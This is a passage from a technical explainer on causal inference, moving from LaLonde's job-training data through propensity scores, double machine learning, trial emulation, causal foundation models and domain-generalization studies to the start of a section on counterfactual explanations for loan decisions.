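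Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba challenged LaLonde's pessimism in 1999. They recovered his data from old tapes and kept the 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were on file. Most later studies use this subsample, in which the raw comparisons are badly confounded:

| Comparison group for the 185 trained men | Difference in 1978 earnings |
|---|---|
| Randomised controls | +$1,794 |
| CPS survey members | −$8,497 |
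| PSID survey members | −$15,204 |

Dehejia and Wahba got close to $1,794 from the survey data. They attributed this to comparing the trained men only with similar survey members, whom they identified using propensity scores.

### Matching and propensity scores

To measure the effect of training in LaLonde's problem, we need to know what the trained men would have earned without it. We can estimate this from the earnings of survey members with the same age, schooling and work history. This matching works well with two or three characteristics. With ten, including two years of earnings, few men have a close match, and poor matches reintroduce bias.

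The propensity score reduces the ten characteristics to one number. It is the probability of treatment (A = 1) given the recorded characteristics L:

e(L) = P(A = 1 | L).

In 1983, Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved that if adjusting for all of L removes the confounding, so does adjusting for the propensity score e(L) alone, which is the probability of treatment given L. Suppose that young single men and older married men each have a 30% chance of treatment. The treated and untreated people with a score of 0.3 then contain both kinds of men in the same proportions, so the mix cannot explain a difference in their outcomes. An analyst can match people on the score, or weight each person by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received.

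Weighting gives the right answer in the hospital example from section 1, where doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5. The 240 severe and 90 mild patients who recovered with treatment therefore count as 240 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 750 per 1,000, or 75%. For untreated patients the weights are swapped, so the 40 severe and 320 mild patients who recovered count as 40 × 5 + 320 × 1.25 = 600 per 1,000, or 60%. The difference is 15 points, the same as with the back-door formula.

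Propensity scores also show where overlap fails. If a trained man's score is close to 1, hardly any survey member resembles him. Many of the 185 trained men had scores outside the range found among survey members, while a large share of survey members had scores close to zero. Imbens and Xu therefore trim both groups. Discarding thousands of survey members barely reduces precision, because the small number of trained men already limits it. But if trimming also removes some trained men, the estimate no longer applies to everyone who was trained.

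### Doubly robust estimation

Analysts have to estimate propensity scores with a model, which may be wrong. They could instead model the outcome, predicting each person's result with treatment, μ₁(L), and without it, μ₀(L), but those models may be wrong too. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches and needs only one of them to be right. It averages this quantity over everyone:

μ₁(L) − μ₀(L) + A(Y − μ₁(L)) / e(L) − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀(L)) / (1 − e(L)).

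The first two terms are the outcome models' estimate of the effect. The other two correct that estimate using the models' weighted errors on the real data.

Suppose the hospital's outcome models ignore severity and predict a 66% recovery rate for anyone treated and 72% for anyone untreated, giving an estimated effect of −6 points. Among treated patients, 240 severe cases recovered when the model predicted 264, and 90 mild cases recovered when it predicted 66. With the weights above, the correction for the treated is −24 × 1.25 + 24 × 5 = 90 per 1,000, or 9 points. For the untreated it is −32 × 5 + 32 × 1.25 = −120 per 1,000, or −12 points. The total is −6 + 9 − (−12) = 15 points, so the correct propensity scores correct the error from the bad outcome models. If instead the outcome models are right and the scores are wrong, the outcome models' errors average zero within each group of patients,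 so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate.

### Double machine learning

Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets analysts use flexible learners such as random forests for both models. The simplest version assumes that

Y = θA + g(L) + ε,

where θ is the effect, g can be any function of the characteristics, and ε is noise that averages zero whatever A and L are. Averaging over people with the same L gives

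E[Y | L] = θ e(L) + g(L).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes g:

Y − E[Y | L] = θ (A − e(L)) + ε.

The analyst therefore trains one model to predict the outcome from L and another to predict the treatment from L, then regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ. In the hospital, the correct predictions are recovery rates of 56% for severe cases and 82% for mild ones, and treatment rates of 80% and 20%. The slope is then 0.15. (When the effect varies, as it does here, the slope is an average that gives more weight to groups in which treatment was closer to fifty-fifty. The two hospital groups happen to get equal weight.)

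Now suppose that the outcome model is off by δ_Y(L) and the treatment model by δ_A(L). The numerator of the slope is the average product of the two residuals. Multiplied out, it contains some terms with only one of these errors. Those terms average zero, because each error depends only on L, and the true residuals average zero at every value of L. In a large sample, the bias that remains is

(average of δ_A δ_Y − θ × average of δ_A²) / average of (estimated treatment residual)².

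Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors, so small errors add little bias. Suppose the learners pull their predictions towards the average, giving treatment rates of 70% and 30% and recovery rates of 58% and 80%. The estimated effect is then 12.9 points, which is 2.1 points too low. Halving the errors raises the estimate to 14.5 points and cuts the bias to about a quarter.

This reasoning fails if a model has memorised the data, because its errors then depend on each person's noise. Analysts avoid this with cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part using models trained on the others. But cross-fitting does not correct for a confounder missing from L, because the noise ε is then related to treatment even after adjusting for L.

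### Forty years of better estimators

Imbens and Xu ran ten estimators, including all the kinds described above, on Dehejia and Wahba's subsample. They ran them with the full surveys and again after trimming, which changes the experimental benchmark because it changes which people they are estimating the effect for.

| Survey data | Experimental benchmark | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, full | $1,794 | All positive, several near the benchmark |
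| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | Closer together, centred on the benchmark |
| PSID, full | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | All negative |

The table omits the raw differences. After trimming, the choice of estimator mattered much less, but estimators that agreed could still be wrong. The trimmed PSID estimates were all similar and negative, which is the wrong sign, although their standard errors were too large to rule out the benchmark. On LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks data on 1974 earnings, most estimates from modern methods were also negative. Imbens and Xu conclude that the famous CPS subsample is an outlier.

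Even there, the average estimate could be accurate while the estimates for particular kinds of people were not. In the experiment, estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full CPS data, the same method gave a range of −$5,667 to $7,102, and training had apparently harmed more than a quarter of the men who received it. A programme that used the CPS estimates to choose whom to train would have turned away many men for no good reason.

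Analysts usually have no experimental benchmark, so Imbens and Xu recommend placebo tests, which estimate an effect known to be zero. The training happened after 1975, so it cannot have changed earnings in 1975. Imbens and Xu stopped adjusting for 1975 earnings and employment and used 1975 earnings as the outcome. Every estimator applied to the survey data found a large negative "effect". The two groups of men may differ in some unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, or 1975 earnings may simply be an important confounder, which the main analysis does adjust for. The failed test doesn't prove that the $1,794 match was luck, but an analyst without the experiment would have had little reason to trust the estimate.

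A study of Massachusetts lottery players did much better on the same kind of test. It estimated how winning more money affects later earnings, and it had records of six earlier years of earnings. The placebo estimates supported the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

### Repeating drug trials with insurance records

One job-training programme cannot show how often these methods work. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss report a larger test from 2023, RCT-DUPLICATE. For each of 32 drug trials, the researchers wrote down who was eligible, which treatments the trial compared, and what counted as an outcome. They looked in three US insurance databases for patients who had started the same drugs, and used propensity scores to match them on more than 100 characteristics. They registered every protocol before comparing outcomes.

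Most of the results are hazard ratios, where a figure below 1 means that the drug lowered the rate of events such as heart attacks. A few examples show the range:

| Trial | Trial result | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
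| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the confounding in LEADER and reversed a misleading result in HORIZON-PFT, but in PARADIGM-HF it moved the estimate further from the trial's. CAROLINA is especially useful evidence because the researchers did their analysis while the trial was still running, so they could not have tuned the analysis to match the trial's result.

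Across the 32 trials, the correlation between trial and database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that could be emulated closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Some trials were hard to emulate because, for example, insurance records contain no placebo and patients in ordinary care stop taking their drugs sooner. These figures probably overstate how well database studies reproduce trial results in general, because the researchers selected trials that looked feasible to emulate and devised the measure of closeness only after the main analysis.

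*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a broader set of 106 emulations from 49 studies, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE.

| Emulations | Pairs | Correlation with trial | Estimate within trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% |
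| 2026 review, close | 62 | 0.83 | 79% |

Because of chance, repeating a trial with the same number of patients would give an estimate inside the first trial's interval only about 83% of the time. In the last column, 88% is therefore about as good as a repeat trial, while 66% is clearly worse. A correlation can be high even when every estimate is biased in the same direction. In the review, the emulations and trials differed by only 3% on average, but emulations based on insurance claims gave ratios about 11% lower than the trials. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which combined 29 earlier reviews, likewise found little difference on average but "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons.

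Wang, Tang and colleagues argue that most disagreements arise because the emulation and the trial address different questions, not because observational data are inherently unreliable. Rachel Heyard and colleagues' earlier analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE supports this. They traced much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, patients who had to stop an existing drug on entering the trial, and drugs that took time to work. But in the larger review, the best combination of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Wang and Schneeweiss are more cautious, saying that design differences, chance and leftover confounding are hard to separate. Their caution seems right, because a database without enough detail to reproduce a trial's design will often also lack important confounders.

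### Causal foundation models and automated analysts

Some recent systems automate the choice of estimator or do without a separate one. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe neural networks that take in a whole dataset and return an estimated effect in one pass, without any training on that dataset. Developers train such a network in advance by repeating four steps:

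1. Draw a random structural causal model from a very broad prior.
2. Run it to produce a dataset of the kind an observational study would collect.
3. Replace the treatment equation with a fixed value, as do(x) requires, to find the true effect.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives the true effect a higher probability when it receives the dataset.

After enough repetitions, the network approximates the posterior that Bayes' rule would give under that prior, in effect doing the inference for every dataset in advance.

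The prior over simulated models therefore contains the causal assumptions. CausalPFN, one of the first such networks, learned only from simulations without unmeasured confounders. Do-PFN also learned from simulations with them, so it can report more uncertainty when unmeasured confounders might be present. CausalPFN's developers proved that its estimate converges to the true effect only if that effect is identifiable under the models in its prior. A user can't tell from the output whether this holds for a real dataset. Stith and colleagues say that nobody has yet published research on the quality of these priors.

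Stith and colleagues report that causal foundation models match or beat conventional estimators tuned for each dataset. Their benchmark uses the recorded characteristics of the men in LaLonde's data but simulates earnings from those characteristics alone, so there is no unmeasured confounding. It is a demanding test of adjustment for recorded differences, but it leaves out unmeasured confounding, the main reason researchers doubt the real survey comparisons.

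A less radical option keeps the doubly robust formula and uses a pretrained network for its two predictive models. TabPFN, a popular network for predicting one column of a table from the others, was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets, also drawn from random structural causal models (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *TabPFN*). Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026, *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, not yet peer reviewed) tested it on simulated data with a known effect. When confounding took a complicated form, estimates using TabPFN and similar networks were off by less than 10% on average, and about 90% of their 95% intervals contained the true effect. The best conventional combination of learners was off by 15%, and only 66% of its intervals contained the true effect.

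With 200 people and no cross-fitting, TabPFN's coverage fell to 66% even in a simple simulation, apparently because it had memorised who was treated. Weckstein and colleagues also ran simulations using the real characteristics of mothers and children, but they again generated the treatments and outcomes themselves, without hidden confounding. The results are good evidence that better prediction improves adjustment, but they don't show what happens when a confounder is missing.

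Language-model agents also choose the analysis. Wu and Lu (2026) cite Causal AI Scientist and Causal-Copilot as systems that automate the whole workflow. Their own agent, CauProphet, keeps a written record of its causal hypotheses and the evidence for each, revises it as results come in, and calls statistical tools to estimate effects. A person can read this record and object to it, but its probabilities deserve some caution because they come from confidence levels the language model assigned to its own claims.

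Wu and Lu checked CauProphet's effect estimates on three simulated causal models with 800 observations each, and its average error was lower than that of the agents they compared it with. They also tested it on forecasting news events and next-day stock returns, but an agent can forecast both from correlations. None of these tests compares an effect estimate with the result of a randomised experiment. LaLonde's data would be a harder test, because the agent would have to choose among analyses that fit the data about equally well but give estimates that differ by thousands of dollars.

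### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Imbens and Xu name sensitivity analysis, along with placebo tests, as one of the two main responses to unmeasured confounding. The analyst works out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest version, a hidden yes-or-no factor biases the estimated effect by

bias = γ × δ,

where γ is the factor's effect on the outcome and δ is how much more common it is among treated people than among otherwise similar untreated ones.

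The formula gives the correct bias in the hospital example. The recovery rate for severe patients is 30 percentage points lower than for mild patients with treatment and 40 points lower without it, so γ averages −35 points. The share of severe patients is 60 points higher among the treated. Ignoring severity therefore produces a bias of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, or −21 points, which equals the raw difference of −6 points minus the true effect of 15.

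Suppose the hospital records severity but not fitness, and doctors prefer to treat fitter patients. Fitness could account for the whole 15-point effect if, for example, it raised the recovery rate by 30 percentage points and were 50 points more common among treated patients. The resulting bias would be about 70% as large as the bias from severity. A doctor who knows the ward can judge whether that is plausible.

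LaLonde's CPS comparison is much more fragile, because adjustment has to move the estimate from −$8,497 to about $1,794, a change of nearly $10,300. Unrecorded differences that caused only 17% as much bias as the recorded ones could therefore account for the entire estimated benefit.

We cannot tell from such a calculation whether the hidden confounder exists. Comparing it with recorded confounders is reassuring only if the records include the most important ones, and we cannot confirm that from the data. A Bayesian can put a prior on the bias instead of quoting a threshold. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty better than one that assumes no bias, but its extra width depends on someone's judgment of how large the bias might be. Both approaches cover only confounding. In the IMPACT emulation, the researchers had trouble measuring repeated events in insurance records and had to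 compare the time to the first event instead. Allowing for hidden confounders would not correct this problem.

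## Whether causal features help a model in new settings

Propensity scores and double machine learning estimate the effect of a treatment. Some researchers hope that causal knowledge can also improve ordinary forecasts, because a model trained in one hospital or state usually becomes less accurate in another. They propose predicting an outcome only from its causes. They argue that local habits may change how an illness appears in the records, but its causes should work the same way everywhere.

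### Predicting from causes alone

Suppose X is how heavily someone has smoked, Y is the damage to their lungs and Z is how much they cough, each measured from its average (an invented example):

Y = X + e

Z = Y + n

Here e and n are random noise, and X, e and n are independent, each with variance 1. Smoking causes lung damage, and coughing is an effect of that damage. Machine-learning researchers call such an effect an anti-causal feature.

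A model that uses only smoking predicts that Y equals X. Its error is e, so its average squared error is 1. Coughing provides information about e, since Z − X = e + n. Half of the variance in that difference comes from e, so the best guess for e is (Z − X)/2, and the best prediction of Y is X + (Z − X)/2 = (X + Z)/2. The error of this prediction is (e − n)/2, which has an average square of 0.5.

If we apply both models, unchanged, at a hospital where Z = cY + n, the first model's error is still 1, while the second model's is (c² − 3c + 3)/2.

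| Link between damage and coughing | Error using X | Error using (X + Z)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, as in training | 1 | 0.5 |
| c = 0.5, half as strong | 1 | 0.875 |
| c = 0, no link | 1 | 1.5 |
| c = −1, reversed | 1 | 3.5 |

The model that uses only the cause does better if c falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.6. A reversal could happen if, for example, doctors give the strongest cough medicine to the sickest patients, much as intensive care made asthma look protective. But after a mild shift, the model with both features still does better.

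Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theory behind the causal approach. A predictor built on the direct causes of Y has the best worst case:

θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

X is the set of all features, f_θ is the prediction, ℓ is the loss (such as squared error), and Q ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce. In the smoking example, putting any fixed weight on coughing makes the error unbounded if c can be arbitrarily large. The result requires that the features include every direct cause of Y and that the process producing Y stay the same. Even then, it applies only to the worst possible hospital, and the next hospital may be much like the last one.

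### Searching for relationships that stay the same

Modellers often don't know which features are causes. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for them by comparing environments, such as hospitals. For every set S of features, it tests whether

P(Y | features in S) is the same in every environment.

It then returns only the features found in every set that passes. If the assumptions hold, all the returned features are true causes, at a confidence level the user chooses.

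Suppose c = 1 in one hospital and c = 0.5 in a second, and smoking varies more among patients in the second. Coughing alone fails the test, and so do smoking and coughing together, because the link between coughing and lung damage differs between the hospitals. The empty set also fails, because lung damage varies more in the second hospital. Smoking alone passes, so the method returns smoking. But if smoking had the same distribution in both hospitals, the empty set would also pass, and the method would return nothing. It also returns nothing if every set fails, for example because an unrecorded cause differs between the hospitals.

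Testing every set becomes impractical with many features. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to avoid this. IRM trains a model in two parts: φ turns the features into a summary, and f turns the summary into a prediction. If R^e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R^e(f ∘ φ), with f the best possible predictor from φ in every environment.

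Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, pools the data and drops the condition on f. In hospitals with c = 1 and c = −1, the summary (X + Z)/2 violates that condition because the best f multiplies the summary by 1 in the first hospital and by −1 in the second. The summary X meets the condition because the best multiplier is 1 in both hospitals.

IRM can still fail to favour a cause over an effect when there are too few training environments, as Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2021. In the earlier example with c = 1 and c = 0.5, suppose smoking has the same distribution in both hospitals. If the summary is coughing alone, the best multiplier happens to be 2/3 in both. The average error over the two hospitals is 1, the same as with smoking, so IRM does not favour the cause. In a third hospital with c = −1, the coughing model's error would be 6. A related method, risk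 extrapolation (REx), adds a penalty for errors that vary between environments. That would favour smoking, whose error is 1 in both hospitals, over coughing, whose errors are 0.67 and 1.33.

### Tests on 16 real datasets

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal approach on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into domains. For each task, they trained models on data from some domains, chose the models that were most accurate in those domains, and measured their accuracy in a held-out domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results, including tree ensembles and neural networks.

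They classified the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the reverse was hard to argue. "Arguably causal" features also included plausible causes and those that might run in both directions. For predicting whether someone has diabetes, the groups looked like this:

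| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | 17, including the 4 above | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, having health insurance |
| All | 25 | |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within the margin of error. Models that used features classed as "arguably causal" came second, and models that used only causal features came last. The drop in accuracy outside the training domains was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, because that model predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone.

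Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, as adding coughing does in the smoking example when the shift is mild.

The comparison with the strictly causal features is a somewhat unfair test of the theory, which assumes that the model has every direct cause. For the two intensive-care datasets, Nastl and Hardt labelled five of 7,491 features as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features mostly predicted the most common outcome, so they had too little information to be useful in any setting. The arguably causal features provide a better test. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy with them was indistinguishable from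 the drop with all features. This is good evidence that removing the other features didn't make models more robust, but weaker evidence that it did much harm.

Specialised causal methods did not change the results. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM, REx and three similar methods, and none of the five improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried causal discovery algorithms, which infer causes from the data. They used invariant causal prediction, PC, which finds causal graphs that could explain the independences among the variables, and FCI, which also allows for hidden common causes.

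| Algorithm | Tasks in which it named any cause |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 1 of 6 |
| PC | 4 of 14 |
| FCI | 1 of 14 |

The causal discovery algorithms selected some implausible causes. For example, PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more likely a result. Models trained on the features the algorithms selected never outperformed models trained on the arguably causal features.

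Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few labelling mistakes could explain their findings by removing or adding single features and by trying 500 random subsets of features per task. Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set in a new domain. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is one of the most obvious causes in the whole study.

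### Stable effects and shifting causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the benchmark does not contradict causal theory, because the theory's assumptions did not hold in it. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they examined how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between domains, which they call concept shift. Many features labelled causal had the largest shifts, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while many other features barely shifted. A true causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were confounding the relationships.

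A change to the smoking example shows why this favours using all the features. Suppose the effect of smoking on the lungs is half as strong in the new hospital, so Y = 0.5X + e, while coughing still follows Z = Y + n. The error of the model that uses only smoking rises from 1 to 1.25, while the error of the model that also uses coughing rises only from 0.5 to 0.56, because coughing still reflects the actual damage.

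Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case that the causal model wins. They generated data from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r contains the others. They trained with s = 1 and tested with s = −1. But in this equation r helps to produce y, so the simulation is better evidence for choosing stable features than for choosing causes. Their reply defends the theory at some cost to its usefulness. If careful researchers with access to the medical literature can't reliably pick out causes whose effects are stable, other modellers will struggle to do so as well. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

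Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In an invented example, the severity of an illness, U, differs between towns, and nobody records it. Patients take a dose X = U + v of a medicine, and their health is Y = X − 2U + e, where v and e are noise. In a town with U = 0, the average dose and average health are both 0. In a town with U = 3, the average dose is 3 and average health is −3. The medicine improves health in both towns, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that people who take more of it are less healthy.

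No single line relating dose to health fits every town. A model that is also given the town's average dose m can predict X − 2m, which is correct for both towns and for a third with U = 6. A non-causal feature that reflects severity, such as the number of hospital beds in use, would help for the same reason. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment, and that proxies for the confounder are valuable even if they do not affect the outcome.

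They also retested Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. Reddy and colleagues presented the same results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The table shows average accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
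| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Models using all features beat those using only the strictly causal ones with all five methods, but models using the arguably causal features did slightly better still with three of them. These figures average over random settings rather than using each method's best, so they are a rougher test than the original. The largest difference in the table is between models with four to a dozen features and models with most of them.

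Reddy and colleagues' example of hidden confounding is convincing, but their general argument has gaps. Write I(A; B) for how much information A gives about B, and E for the environment. When X causes Y, their main theorem relies on two inequalities:

I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ) and I(φ; E) ≤ I(φ; E | Y).

By the chain rule of information theory, I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) always equals I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y). The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both hold only when it is zero. Hidden confounding does not generally guarantee that. Their measurements are also doubtful, because they report a concept shift of 2.1 for diabetes, and information about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed one bit. The shifts they measured could also have other causes. They note that states set their own eligibility rules for food stamps, and different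 rules change who receives food stamps even without a confounder.

### What a robust agent has to know

A theorem seems to point the other way from the benchmark. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that adapts to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. An "agent" here is anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal, including a classifier. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score. The theorem has demanding conditions:

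- The agent's decision does not affect the things that determine its score. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a doctor choosing a treatment may not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so there is something to adapt to.
- The agent has low regret under every "local intervention" on every variable in the environment, hidden ones included, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it, for example by swapping yes and no.
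- The agent knows which intervention is in force.

If regret never exceeds δ, the agent's decisions determine a causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is zero, they determine the exact causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences the score. This holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as those where effects cancel perfectly.

The proof recovers the model by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster bets at even odds on whether untreated patients in the imaginary hospital will recover, without seeing how ill they are. We know the stakes but not the recovery rates.

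1. Make every patient's illness mild, then prevent recovery in a random share of them. The forecaster stops betting on recovery when that share reaches 37.5%. At that point the chance of recovery must be one half, so 0.625 × r_mild = 0.5 and r_mild is 80%.
2. Now make a random share of patients severely ill and the rest mildly ill. The forecaster switches when 75% are severe, so 0.75 × r_severe + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5 and r_severe is 40%.

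These are the rates in the hospital program, and they are causal because we set the severity from outside.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result for agents that act over many steps. The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent can pursue long combinations of goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks. It can either press a red button and then open the door at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. If the robot switches from blue to red as k rises past about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time.

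Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the error in each probability shrinks as 1/√n for goals with n steps, even if the agent usually fails. A goal with 10,000 steps would therefore give about ten times the precision of one with 100. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no general agent is equally good at every goal, so it derives separate guarantees for each transition between states. These results cover the effects of the agent's own actions in an environment with fixed rules, so they are less relevant to new settings than the 2024 theorem.

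Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract a readable causal model from any sufficiently robust system. This would help in checking a neural network's assumptions, but so far they have demonstrated it only in simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. According to Levine, it is an open problem how many queries the extraction would take if each revealed only one action. He also points out that the theorem does not establish whether the agent represents the model internally, and that answering this requires experiments on the network itself.

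### Why the theorem and the benchmark are compatible

Having a causal model is different from using only causal features. In the hospital where coughing is reversed, with Z = −Y + n, an agent that knows the causal model and is told about the reversal will predict (X − Z)/2. Its error is 0.5, as low as in the original hospital. For any c, the best prediction has an error of 1/(1 + c²), which is never worse than the error of 1 from smoking alone. The ideal agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore uses coughing whenever it is informative, and needs the causal model to work out how much weight to give it.

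The models in the benchmark were not told what had changed, and each faced only the shift in its dataset, whereas the theorem requires success under every possible local intervention. The winning models were not necessarily robust, either. In Reddy and colleagues' test, the accuracy of XGBoost with all features fell from 85% in the training domains to 77% in new ones. A model can outperform the others tested and still have high regret, because regret is measured against the best possible forecast.

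The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn the causal model it needs. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new domains involves a hidden causal discovery problem, which can't be solved if the training data don't contain enough information to determine the causes. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, discovery algorithms usually failed to identify any causes. For datasets like theirs, the practical advice is to use all the features and check the model on data from the new setting.

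Nastl and Hardt say "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to provide real datasets where the techniques succeed. They suggest predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one promising case. Sending patients home is a much more severe shift than moving a model to another state. But testing this case would need new data, because all 14,199 of the original patients were in hospital.

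### Conflicts between fairness, privacy and robustness

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues extended the case for causal models in a 2026 position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They describe each goal of trustworthy AI as a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes:

| Goal | The model's behaviour should not change when |
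|---|---|
| Fairness | a protected attribute, such as age or sex, changes |
| Robustness | the environment changes |
| Privacy | one person's data enter or leave the training set |
| Explainability | irrelevant inputs change (it should respond predictably to relevant ones) |

A model can raise its accuracy on the training data by using every correlation, so pursuing that accuracy conflicts with all four goals. The goals can also conflict with one another. For example, adding noise to protect privacy can harm small groups most, because the data on them are already sparse. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal graph reduces these conflicts by letting designers block particular paths and leave the rest alone.

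They illustrate this with a simulation of hospital readmissions. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, which they treat as a legitimate path, and through insurance type, which they treat as unfair. The measurements also contain artefacts specific to each hospital. A standard fairness penalty can't separate the effects of the two age paths, so it weakens both and loses accuracy. The explicit causal model drops insurance, age and the artefacts. It scored best of the five methods on fairness, privacy and explainability.

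Those three wins were almost guaranteed. The simulation measures fairness by how little predictions respond to insurance type, and explainability by the share of variation that comes from causally justified features. A model that leaves out all other features will do well on both measures whatever the data. Robustness was less predictable because it depended on forecasts for an unseen hospital. On that test, the explicit causal model did worse than a method that had no full graph but altered the insurance data and trained across several hospitals. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single simulated system, chosen to illustrate their argument.

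The benchmark provides little evidence that dropping features that aren't causes makes models more robust in general. Richens and Everitt's theorem, which Binkyte and colleagues cite to support their position, doesn't imply that such features should be dropped. Binkyte and colleagues concede that a wrong graph can impose the wrong constraints, and that training in many environments doesn't help if all of them share the same confounding.

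The argument is stronger for fairness, which Nastl and Hardt did not test. Two models can make equally accurate forecasts while one relies on laboratory results and the other on insurance type. To treat them differently, someone has to say how age leads to readmission and which of those paths are acceptable. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on the graph may still disagree about which paths are acceptable. If a hospital decides that insurance type is an unfair basis for decisions, it should block that path even if forecasts get worse. The hospital can decide whether to keep the measurement artefacts by testing the model on patients from elsewhere.

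## Telling people refused a loan what to change

Fairness rules govern which paths a model may use, but a person the model turns down usually wants to know what would have led to approval. Suppose a bank automatically scores loan applications and approves those above a threshold. Its staff might want to read the whole model, as doctors could with the pneumonia curves, but the applicant needs only one or two changes that would be enough for approval. Researchers call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse.

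### Searching for the nearest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving the applicant a short statement, such as that the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. Producing this counterfactual explanation doesn't require anyone to explain how the model works. A computer searches for the application closest to the real one that gets the desired score. If x is the real application, x′ a changed one, f the model and y′ the desired score, the search minimises

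λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and d is the distance between the two applications. The search repeats with larger values of λ until the score is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

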